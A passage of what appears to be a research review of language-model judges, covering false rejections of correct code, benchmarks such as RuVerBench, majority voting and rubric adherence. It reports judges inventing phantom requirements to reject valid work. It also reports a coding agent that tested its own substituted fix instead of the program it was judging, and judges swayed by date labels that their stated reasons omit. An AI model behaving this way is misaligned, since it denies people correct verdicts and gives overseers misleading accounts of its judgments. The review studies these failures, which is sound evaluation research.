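| 2026 judges, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| 2026 judges, labels checked with stronger tests, Java included | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| 2026 judges, disputed programs also checked against the task | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Under the same scoring, the newer judges rejected about a third as many correct programs as the original judges did. The full prompt still made all six stricter on the labels checked with stronger tests. The figures in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a judge had rejected.

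The effect was also smaller for more capable models within the same family. On the labels checked with stronger tests, the full prompt raised false rejection by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The effect was similarly smaller for Qwen's larger model.

A judge that can run code may still not test the program it was given. Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, judge the HumanEval programs with the full prompt. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. The agent ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Running the fix can show that it works, but provides no evidence that the original program was broken.

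The full prompt also produces useful fixes and explanations. When the newer judges correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests, and 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug, as graded by a separate model. Farrag estimates that for every 100 programs, ten of them buggy, the full prompt causes about two extra false rejections and provides nine working fixes. This is worthwhile for a programmer who reads the comments, but an automated system that uses only the verdict gets the extra false rejections without the fixes.

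In Mahmud's hardware results, the twelve models still varied widely in how many correct modules they rejected, from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. Yet eleven of the twelve missed no more than 3.5% of the bugs. Asking the same model five times and taking a majority vote did not help, because all five answers were identical for more than 90% of the modules.

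### The Fix-guided Verification Filter

Jin and Chen's remedy uses the judge's own fix as evidence. The Fix-guided Verification Filter acts only when a judge answers no and supplies a corrected program. GPT-4o generates extra test inputs that should stay within the task description, and the filter then runs both the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and the extra inputs. There are four main outcomes:

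- Both programs pass and give the same outputs. The fix was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to yes.
- The original passes and the fix fails. The judge has damaged a working program, so the filter changes the verdict to yes.
- The original fails and the fix passes. The judge has repaired a real fault, so the verdict stays no.
- Both fail. The extra inputs may go beyond the task, so the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, with the failed tests as guidance. After two unresolved rounds, the verdict stays no.

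The five judges' average false rejection rate with the full prompt fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. No judge's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 points. Some starting rates differ from the main results. Claude's on HumanEval, for example, was 46.0% instead of 36.0%. The fall in false rejection is much larger than such differences.

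The method needs code that runs and tests good enough to expose a fault. If the tests are weak, a buggy program can pass them while the judge's imperfect fix fails, and the filter then accepts the buggy program. But running the original program against thorough tests would settle most verdicts without a judge. The benchmark's tests are also part of its standard for correctness, so the filter relies on part of the answer key. Market reports and medical answers have no comparable code or tests.

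Farrag found that the released MBPP test file defined its checks but never called them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The filter's results on MBPP therefore came from comparing the two programs and detecting crashes, without any check against the expected answers.

With the tests repaired and the newer judges, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs. The false rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the false acceptance rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. Farrag got almost the same result using only the examples printed in the task descriptions, which a judge would normally have. Of the 62 reversals, 39 happened because the fix behaved exactly like the original program. *CIVER* (2026) uses a related check, which measures how a criticism changes after a repair aimed at the alleged defect.

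The rejections that remained after the filter were often justified. In 82 of them, the original program and the judge's fix gave different outputs on some generated input. Farrag compared these outputs with the task descriptions, which supported the fix in 57 cases and the original, which the benchmark had labeled correct, in two.

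## RuVerBench: checking one criterion at a time in long agent outputs

Some of the judges' apparent errors on MBPP were errors in the answer key. RuVerBench, a benchmark from June 2026, has a more careful key, because two groups of people labelled every item independently. It also uses long outputs from agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, instead of short programs. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one output with one criterion, labelled met or not met. The output is a research report in 1,615 items and the log of a coding agent's run in the other 843. A log contains the agent's messages, tool calls and results, and can run to 180 turns.

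The developers removed about 6% of the collected criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, they removed instructions to use the most up-to-date information unless the task fixed a source or a date. They also dropped criteria that called for a subjective preference or combined several independent conditions. A hired team and an internal group then labelled the rest and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.808. The developers resolved the 235 or so disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

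The table compares the best judge's balanced accuracy with that of the people who did the labelling:

| | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Hired team | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal group | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Average of the two groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The comparison slightly favors the people, because wherever the two groups agreed, their answer became the final label. A mistake they shared therefore counts as correct, and a judge that avoids it is marked wrong. On coding runs, only 145 of the 843 criteria are unmet, so one false acceptance lowers balanced accuracy as much as about five false rejections.

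### Partial satisfaction and requirement expansion

RuVerBench describes two main kinds of error. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts some of the required evidence as enough and wrongly marks the criterion as met. In requirement expansion, the judge adds a constraint that isn't in the criterion, such as a particular wording or an explanation nobody asked for. Such a constraint is a phantom criterion, and it matches the unstated requirements in Jin and Chen's list of reasons for rejecting code.

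Three of the published examples are clear cases of partial satisfaction:

- A criterion requires one row of a table to include a study's title, its F-test and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion.
- A criterion requires all the information in a report to fall within 2019–2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a report that announced this time frame but used some older evidence.
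- A criterion asks a coding agent to merge similar tests into one test that runs on several inputs. GPT-5.4 accepted a run in which the agent had merged some tests and left other repetitive ones alone.

Only one of the six published examples is a false rejection. A research report met the criterion by describing GitHub's filters for code that matches public repositories. Claude Opus 4.7 judged that it had not, because the report did not explicitly call the filters a necessary mitigation measure.

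In the other two examples, the judge was too lenient because it invented an exemption. One criterion required everything the user sees to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English text because the user had written in English, replacing the written rule with a general norm of matching the user's language. Another criterion required the agent to read a file before editing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted an edit to an unread file because the agent had just created the file and so already knew its contents. That exception is sensible, but the criterion does not include it.

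The developers don't report how many errors of either kind they found. They chose the six examples as illustrations, so the mix can't be used to estimate how common phantom criteria are in long outputs.

### Judges with different standards

Three of the strongest judges differed in how strict they were. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated conditions as requirements even when they were optional or the run had never triggered them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked a missing step. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was permissive and, like Gemini, often accepted partial reasoning or near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting.

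The three judges' errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs. The developers conclude that errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion, but the figures support a weaker version of this claim. If overlap is the number of errors two judges share divided by the number either makes, two independent judges that each got 10% of criteria wrong would overlap by about 5%. The judges therefore share more errors than chance would produce, so some criteria must be harder than others. Still, if two judges make the same number of errors, a 16% overlap means that each shares only about 28% of its errors with the other. When a judge rejects an output for a strange reason, it is reasonable to try a second judge before rewriting the criterion.

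*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found much more overlap between judges' errors than RuVerBench did. One of its judges, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, three language models agreed with it 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Selecting only the most confident errors should make agreement higher. The sample also comes mostly from ratings on a scale, where the human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the criteria given to the judges. Rao and Callison-Burch offer this explanation as exploratory. If it is right, the criteria are at fault, because no judge could have known the conventions. RuVerBench's developers had already removed many such criteria, so its low overlap may not hold for an ordinary rubric.

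A judge's strictness may also come partly from the prompt. RuVerBench uses different prompts for its two kinds of output, adapted from two earlier benchmarks. The coding prompt allows only "success" or "fail" and gives no instruction for requirements that never applied. For instance, a rule about commit messages has no obvious verdict if the agent never committed anything. This gap may be one reason GPT-5.4 tends to fail agents over conditions that were never triggered.

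Differences in strictness between judges can be larger than the differences between models that a benchmark is supposed to measure. *ComplexIF* (2026) had three judges grade the same saved responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The gap of about seven points between the most lenient and strictest judges is almost four times the gap between the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6. These figures don't show which judge was right, since the strictest could be enforcing invented requirements or catching failures the others missed.

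### Flexible and strict wording

The developers tested whether the wording of the prompt changes a judge's accuracy. They added either a flexible or a strict instruction to the default prompt and left the criteria unchanged.

For research reports, the default prompt already instructs the judge to look for equivalent meaning and to reject partial coverage. The flexible version adds "do not require exact keywords". Under the strict version, the judge accepts an answer only if it "explicitly and completely covers the criterion", and rejects coverage that is "implicit, ambiguous, partial, or missing a required detail". The flexible and strict coding prompts differ in the same way, but the default coding prompt has no instructions about equivalent wording or partial success.

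None of the judge prompts has a general rule against adding requirements. The flexible wording rules out only demands for exact words. The default coding prompt comes closest by asking for a strict evaluation according to the description, but a judge could easily read that as a request to be harsh. The human annotators did get such a rule: "Do not add requirements that are not stated in the rubric." They also had to find positive evidence that a criterion was met, and seeing no violation was not enough. The benchmark therefore compares judges with people who had fuller instructions, and the developers did not test the annotators' rules as a judge prompt.

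The strict wording may even call for requirement expansion. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the report on GitHub's filters for leaving a point implicit, and under the strict prompt, that would correctly follow the instructions.

The table shows how many points each judge's overall score changed from its score under the default prompt. The judges appear in order of their scores on coding runs, highest first.

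| Judge | Research, flexible | Research, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

Strict wording helped the weaker judges on coding runs and hurt the stronger ones. The two weakest gained the most from the strict prompt, while Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points with it. The developers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi K2.6's loss counts against this, as does DeepSeek V4 Flash's loss of 8.1 points with the flexible prompt. The weaker judges may have been accepting too much by default. If so, a push toward rejection would correct them but cause false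 rejections from a judge that was already strict enough.

The experiment used a fixed fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding criteria. Roughly 30 of these are unmet if the sample has the usual mix of met and unmet criteria. A single changed verdict on an unmet criterion would then change balanced accuracy by 1.7 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The reported changes also combine false acceptances with false rejections, and the test left out GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, so it cannot show whether flexible wording would have stopped GPT-5.4 from enforcing optional conditions.

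### Several criteria in one call

Checking one criterion at a time means sending the whole output to the judge again for every criterion. Developers often save money by putting several criteria into one call. On research reports, this changed the scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points, with no steady decline as the batches grew. On coding runs the losses were much larger:

| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 |
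|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
| Three | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 |
| Four | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 |
| Five | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 |

All six judges scored lower with four or five criteria per call than with one. The developers suggest that the evidence for a coding criterion is scattered over many tool calls, edits and repairs, so a judge with several criteria has to search the log for several things at once.

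The same loss occurs with much shorter texts. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 criteria for ordinary chatbot answers. When the judges gave their reasons before each verdict, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole checklist at once. For Qwen2.5-32B the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. Asking for reasons first added 6.7 to 9 points, whether the judges saw one criterion or all of them.

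Judges also agreed more closely when they checked each criterion in a separate call and gave reasons. In a smaller test, three judges that read the whole checklist and gave no reasons scored the same model between 55% and 80%. With separate calls and reasons, their scores ranged from 62% to 74%. These figures measure agreement between judges rather than accuracy, and even the accuracy figures in *RubricEval* come partly from comparing models with models. Pan and colleagues used language models to produce most of the labels, which matched human labels on 85% of a sample of 160. On the harder criteria, o3 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 84.8%, but it was also one of the two models whose agreement had determined those labels.

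Batching can change the kind of error as well as the number. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also led the smaller of their two judges, Qwen2.5-3B, to mark more criteria as met at every position in the rubric, especially the early and middle ones. Fewer false rejections after batching would therefore not necessarily mean that the judge had stopped inventing requirements. The study's reference labels are majority votes of three stronger models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models rather than with people.

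Judging each criterion in a separate call adds less to the cost than one might expect from the number of criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once. But the texts there were short, and for a log of 180 turns, sending the log again with each call could make up much more of the cost.

### Why majority voting keeps a consistent phantom criterion

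Another common remedy is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge gives the correct verdict on a criterion with probability p in each call, and the calls are independent, the chance that an odd number k of votes produces the correct verdict is:

P(majority correct) = the sum, for j from (k + 1)/2 to k, of C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k votes are correct. Suppose a judge overlooks something in the bean stew recipe in one call out of ten. Then p = 0.9, and three votes raise the chance of a correct verdict to 97%, while nine votes raise it to 99.9%. Now suppose the judge enforces the phantom criterion about a separate preparation time in 70% of its calls. Voting then makes the mistake more likely. With p = 0.3, three votes lower the chance of a correct verdict to 22%, and nine votes lower it to 10%.

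RuVerBench's results fit this pattern. Repeated votes added at most 1.2 points on research reports and 4.5 points on coding runs, mostly within the first three to five votes. On coding, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine. For about a fifth of the coding criteria, it was wrong in most of its nine runs. On those criteria, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time, three votes 6.5% and seven votes 2.4%. The developers used the same nine runs to select these difficult criteria, so accuracy with nine votes is zero by construction, but the decline from one to seven votes shows how voting reinforces errors the model makes repeatedly.

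*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between repeated votes, where 1 would mean that the votes are always right or wrong together. For juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, it was 0.94 to 0.97. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax juries the correlation was around 0.7, so nine votes still carry less information than 1.5 independent votes.

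RuVerBench tested only repeated votes from one model. Voting across different models should work better if their errors differ as much as those of RuVerBench's three leading judges, but results elsewhere are discouraging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided only as much information as 2 to 2.5 independent votes, and that no way of weighting the votes could recover more. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, no typical jury was significantly more accurate than its best member.

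Pan and colleagues checked four judges against human labels on criteria chosen because judges had disagreed about them. When all four judges gave the same verdict, it matched the human label 96.6% of the time. When they were split, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, while o3 alone was right 79.9%. A split vote is therefore a good reason to have a person check the criterion instead of relying on the majority verdict.

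### False acceptances in proofs and legal answers

Making a judge more lenient to reduce phantom criteria is a bad idea if the judge already accepts too much. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on more than 1,300 university-level mathematical proofs written by five models. Experts with doctoral-level training graded the proofs from 0 to 1, with a pass at 0.9, and accepted 67.7% of them. Seven judges then graded the same proofs with rubrics that experts had refined for each problem. *QEDBENCH* tests a single grade for the whole proof, while RuVerBench tests separate criteria.

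With the rubric that the experts had used, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of them and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8%. False rejection was much rarer, and the highest rate for any judge was DeepSeek-V3's 12.3%. The table gives the rates with a stricter rubric, written for a particular course, which penalized the use of advanced theorems without proof:

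| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

Among 100 proofs with the same share of good ones, GPT-5.2 Pro would wrongly accept about 11 and wrongly reject about 7. The judges are all from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much better at mathematics, so these error rates have probably fallen.

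With the stricter rubric, the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' scores barely changed, going from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and argue that a judge's built-in standards for a good proof outweigh its instructions. But the experts graded only with the more permissive rubric, so if a judge had followed the stricter one perfectly, its scores would have moved away from theirs. The average scores did fall for all five proof-writing models, which suggests that the judges followed the extra instructions to some extent.

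Most verdicts in this set are lenient, but some show signs of invented requirements. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 points lower than the experts on average, and DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 points lower. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to judges penalizing proofs that omit explicit derivations of standard steps, which the experts took for granted. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 points too high. Using the same instruction to be stricter or more lenient in both subjects would improve scoring in one and worsen it in the other.

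Results are more even for legal research. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three attorneys and three language-model judges checked 341 criteria on 45 answers. The paper reports errors as shares of all criteria, so the last two columns convert them into the false acceptance and false rejection rates used elsewhere, based on the 67.7% of criteria that most of the attorneys marked as met.

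| Judge | False acceptances, share of all | False rejections, share of all | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 9.7% | 9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 10% | 15% |

All three judges made more false rejections than false acceptances, partly because twice as many criteria were met as unmet, which left more chances for false rejection. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted a larger share of the unmet criteria than it wrongly rejected of the met ones, while the other two judges did the reverse. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as their judge because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out, which gives it a pass rate of 66.3%, close to the attorneys' 67.7%.

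That balance keeps the average score accurate, but individual answers can still be misgraded. The legal benchmark fails an answer that misses any criterion, and its rubrics contain nine criteria on average. If GPT-5.4's false rejections were independent, an answer that met all nine would pass only about 37% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys about whether the whole answer passed on 86.7% of the 45 test answers, so its false rejections probably cluster in a few answers.

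## Arena-Hard: overall verdicts that the stated criteria do not explain

RuVerBench's example of requirement expansion was easy to recognize because the judge's explanation included the added requirement. An overall grade can also depend on something the explanation omits. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to create such cases. Six judges chose the better of two answers and gave a brief reason. Each answer carried an invented label, such as a date of 2025 or 1950, and the researchers then swapped the labels. With explanations of factual topics, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled 2025 than when it was labeled 1950. With short stories, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither judge's reasons ever mentioned the dates.

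An old date may be a fair reason to doubt a scientific explanation, but not to reject a story. Labels for the author's gender, however, had little effect on the judges.

An experiment like this has to start with a guess about the hidden influence. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much of a judge's overall verdict is not explained by its own scores on the criteria, whatever the cause.

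### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

Feuer and colleagues studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same question. The judge's prompt limits it to five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style). For each criterion, and then overall, the judge picks one of five labels, from much worse to much better than the baseline, which are converted to scores from 1 to 5.

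Feuer and colleagues call their measure schematic adherence. They fit a regression that predicts the overall verdict from the criterion scores:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The regression finds the weights b that minimize the sum of squared errors. The unexplained share is this sum divided by the sum of squared differences between each verdict and the average verdict. A second version adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, so it can capture rules such as "style counts only if the answer is correct". The final figure comes from whichever version explains more.

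Suppose a rubric has only two criteria, correctness and style, and each combination of scores occurs in two comparisons, one with a long answer to a question about code and one with a short answer to a casual question. One judge averages the two criteria, then adds a point for a long answer and subtracts one for a short one. Another judge ignores length but bases its verdict on correctness alone for code questions and style alone for casual questions.

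| Correctness | Style | Predicted verdict | Length-biased judge (code, casual) | Judge with changing weights (code, casual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Unexplained share | | | 8/12 = 67% | 4/8 = 50% |

The first judge's verdicts depend on length, which is not a stated criterion. The second judge uses only the stated criteria, but the regression still leaves half of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. If a judge added or subtracted the point at random, the regression would leave about as much unexplained as it does for the first judge.

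The results on Arena-Hard varied widely between judges, all of them models from early 2025 or before:

| Judge | Explained by the five scores | Added by squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3% | 3.5% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8% | 3.7% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 2.2% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 2.5% | 60.0–60.6% |
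| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 3.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 2.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges fail to apply the rubric as instructed. The figures are also compatible with less worrying explanations.

### Changing weights, noise and failed readings

The judge's prompt instructs it to consider how much each criterion matters for the task. A judge that follows this instruction will use different weights for different questions, like the second judge in the example, but the main regression fits one set of weights to all questions.

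It is possible to work out how much this could explain. Suppose the five criterion scores vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r. The most extreme case is a judge that bases each verdict on a single criterion and is equally likely to pick any of the five. The unexplained share is then:

unexplained share = 0.8 × (1 − r)

If the criteria are uncorrelated, this gives 80%. Changing weights could therefore, in principle, explain the figures for most of these judges, but not the roughly 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning.

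However, Feuer and colleagues also report correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If that figure describes individual comparisons, changing weights could explain only about 6% of the variation at r = 0.93, because the criteria would nearly always lead to the same verdict. If it describes each model's average scores, it is little evidence about single verdicts. Averages could correlate this strongly because one of the model sets ranges from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, which should do better on most criteria.

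Feuer and colleagues interpret the high correlations as a sign that judges cannot tell the criteria apart. But trained human raters' scores on separate criteria also correlate, at 0.54 to 0.74 for the essays examined in Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). Sunkavalli warns that these raw correlations mostly reflect real ability, since good writers often do well on several criteria. The problem is halo, the extra correlation that arises when a general impression affects every score. Grading each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the median of one halo measure, from 0.31 to 0.16. Feuer and colleagues had the judge score all the criteria in one call, but the ranking of models stayed much the same when they tested some criteria separately.

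The halo effect does not account for the unexplained verdicts either. If one general impression determined all the criterion scores and the overall verdict, the scores would predict the verdict very well.

Random noise is another possible explanation for these verdicts. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a rubric's levels without changing their descriptions, and allowed for noise by using a second run of the same judge as the baseline. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the reversal changed the scores at least as much as the repeat run did. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) ran the Arena-Hard judgments five times to measure this kind of variation. They attribute large unexplained shares mainly to weaknesses in the benchmark's design, but do not separate out the part due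 to noise.

The program also recorded some verdicts wrongly, because it entered a tie when it could not extract a score from the judge's text. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores without reasoning, but for only 0.06% of GPT-4o mini's. These failures are unlikely to be the main cause of the unexplained verdicts, because QwQ-32B's failure rate fell from 5.2% to 0.8% between two sets of models while its unexplained share stayed at about 60%.

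The squares and products added less than four points for any judge, so a simple non-linear rule does not explain the verdicts either. They could still miss a strict rule, such as one that an unsafe answer always loses, if few answers triggered it.

Arena-Hard's published rankings convert the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses. The criteria explain 99.8% of the variation in these ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ratings hide the uncertainty in the verdicts. Combining hundreds of verdicts would also cancel much of the random noise. If the regression has one data point per model, the close fit means little, because the version with squared and product terms has 21 coefficients and one of the model sets has only about a dozen models.

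Human marks can produce similar figures for ordinary reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a comparable regression on teaching assistants' marks for four exam questions. The criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variation on three questions and only 54.2% on the fourth. On that question, the assistants had given 13 students full marks without ticking any criteria and had adjusted 17% of the marks by hand.

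### Trade-offs that the rubric leaves open

A list of criteria does not settle which answer should win when each does better on different criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visitor asking how to get to a campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks one way and stays within twelve words. Each meets two of the four criteria. If the two criteria that the first answer meets have weights of 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. A judge that names a winner must have resolved this trade-off somehow, but its output may not show how.

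To test this without reading errors, the researchers told judges which answer was better on each of five criteria. The judges were to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Six open models without reasoning named winners in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, where each answer was better on at least one criterion. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer when the order was reversed, and that answer always won on more criteria, although the prompt explicitly banned majority voting. With reasoning turned on, three open models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 conflicts.

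Even when it had to read the answers itself, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule and named no winner in any of 400 conflicts. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those 176 it did not state its assumption. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. Still, a rubric writer who wants conflicts settled in a particular way should write the rule down.

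A judge that follows the rule with perfect schematic adherence can still disagree with a person because it scores the criteria differently. In MultiPref, a collection of human ratings, people scored pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues looked at 2,707 comparisons in which the criteria did not conflict. The rater's overall choice contradicted their own criterion scores in only 16 of them. When the same rule was applied to the average scores of the other raters, the result contradicted the original rater's choice in 780.

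### Predicting verdicts without seeing the answer

If a judge's verdict depends on how well the answer meets a criterion, the criterion's text alone should not be enough to determine the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors wrote criteria for answers to medical questions. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether answers from four small models met about 43,000 criteria. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the criteria, without showing it the questions or answers.

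The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88% on criteria held back from training, depending on which model had written the answers. Chance would give 50%. The classifier also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, the benchmark from Sharma and colleagues.

These results do not show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A small model often fails to give an exact drug dose but usually writes politely, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. Training the same classifier on human verdicts for the same answers would be a useful control. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the association, that they have not established causality, and that the results may not extend to other subjects or styles of rubric.

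They therefore ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. The judge classified both correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Guessing at random on each answer would get both right in 25% of pairs.

The second test reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Most of the remaining answers failed both versions. Failing both can be correct, since an answer that never mentions antibiotics neither recommends them nor advises against them, but it could also mean that the judge was biased toward rejection. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small model from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about current judges.

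### Grading with the scoring guidance removed

Removing the rubric is a more direct way to test whether judges use it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) did this with questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote the answers and graded them. On twelve questions, the judges graded the same answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither.

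Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. An ICC of 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Spread is how far apart the judges scored different answers on the five questions where they clearly separated the answers.

| Guidance given to the judges | ICC | Median spread, relative to the full rubric |
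|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria and their levels made no measurable difference as long as the judges had the official answer. Without that too, they had to supply their own standard, and their scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. They became more lenient and less able to separate good answers from bad ones, but did not invent extra demands. The spread of their scores held up on a mathematics question and a civics question, which they could work out themselves, but fell to 30–36% of its original size on questions that needed the official answer.

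No condition kept the criteria while removing the official answer, so the experiment cannot show whether good criteria could replace an official answer. Three of the twelve questions asked for essays and never had an official answer. The judges gave all six writers' essays nearly the same score under every condition.

The ICC can be low because the answers' average scores are close together, even when judges disagree no more than usual. In a separate group of six questions with little or no guidance, the ICC was 0.466, though the judges' scores for a given answer were no further apart than usual. The answers' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.043. If the standard deviation had been 0.22, as with the better-documented questions, the same amount of disagreement would have given an ICC of about 0.96. Most of the six questions asked for essays or other free writing, so the lack of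 guidance may not be what narrowed the scores.

These results show only how well judges agree with each other, since no human marked the exam answers. In an older study, *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave judges increasingly detailed instructions and measured how well their scores correlated with human ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation was 0.414 with a general request to rate quality, 0.468 with the name of the criterion, and 0.469 with a full description of every score. They concluded that detailed instructions help judges only a little.

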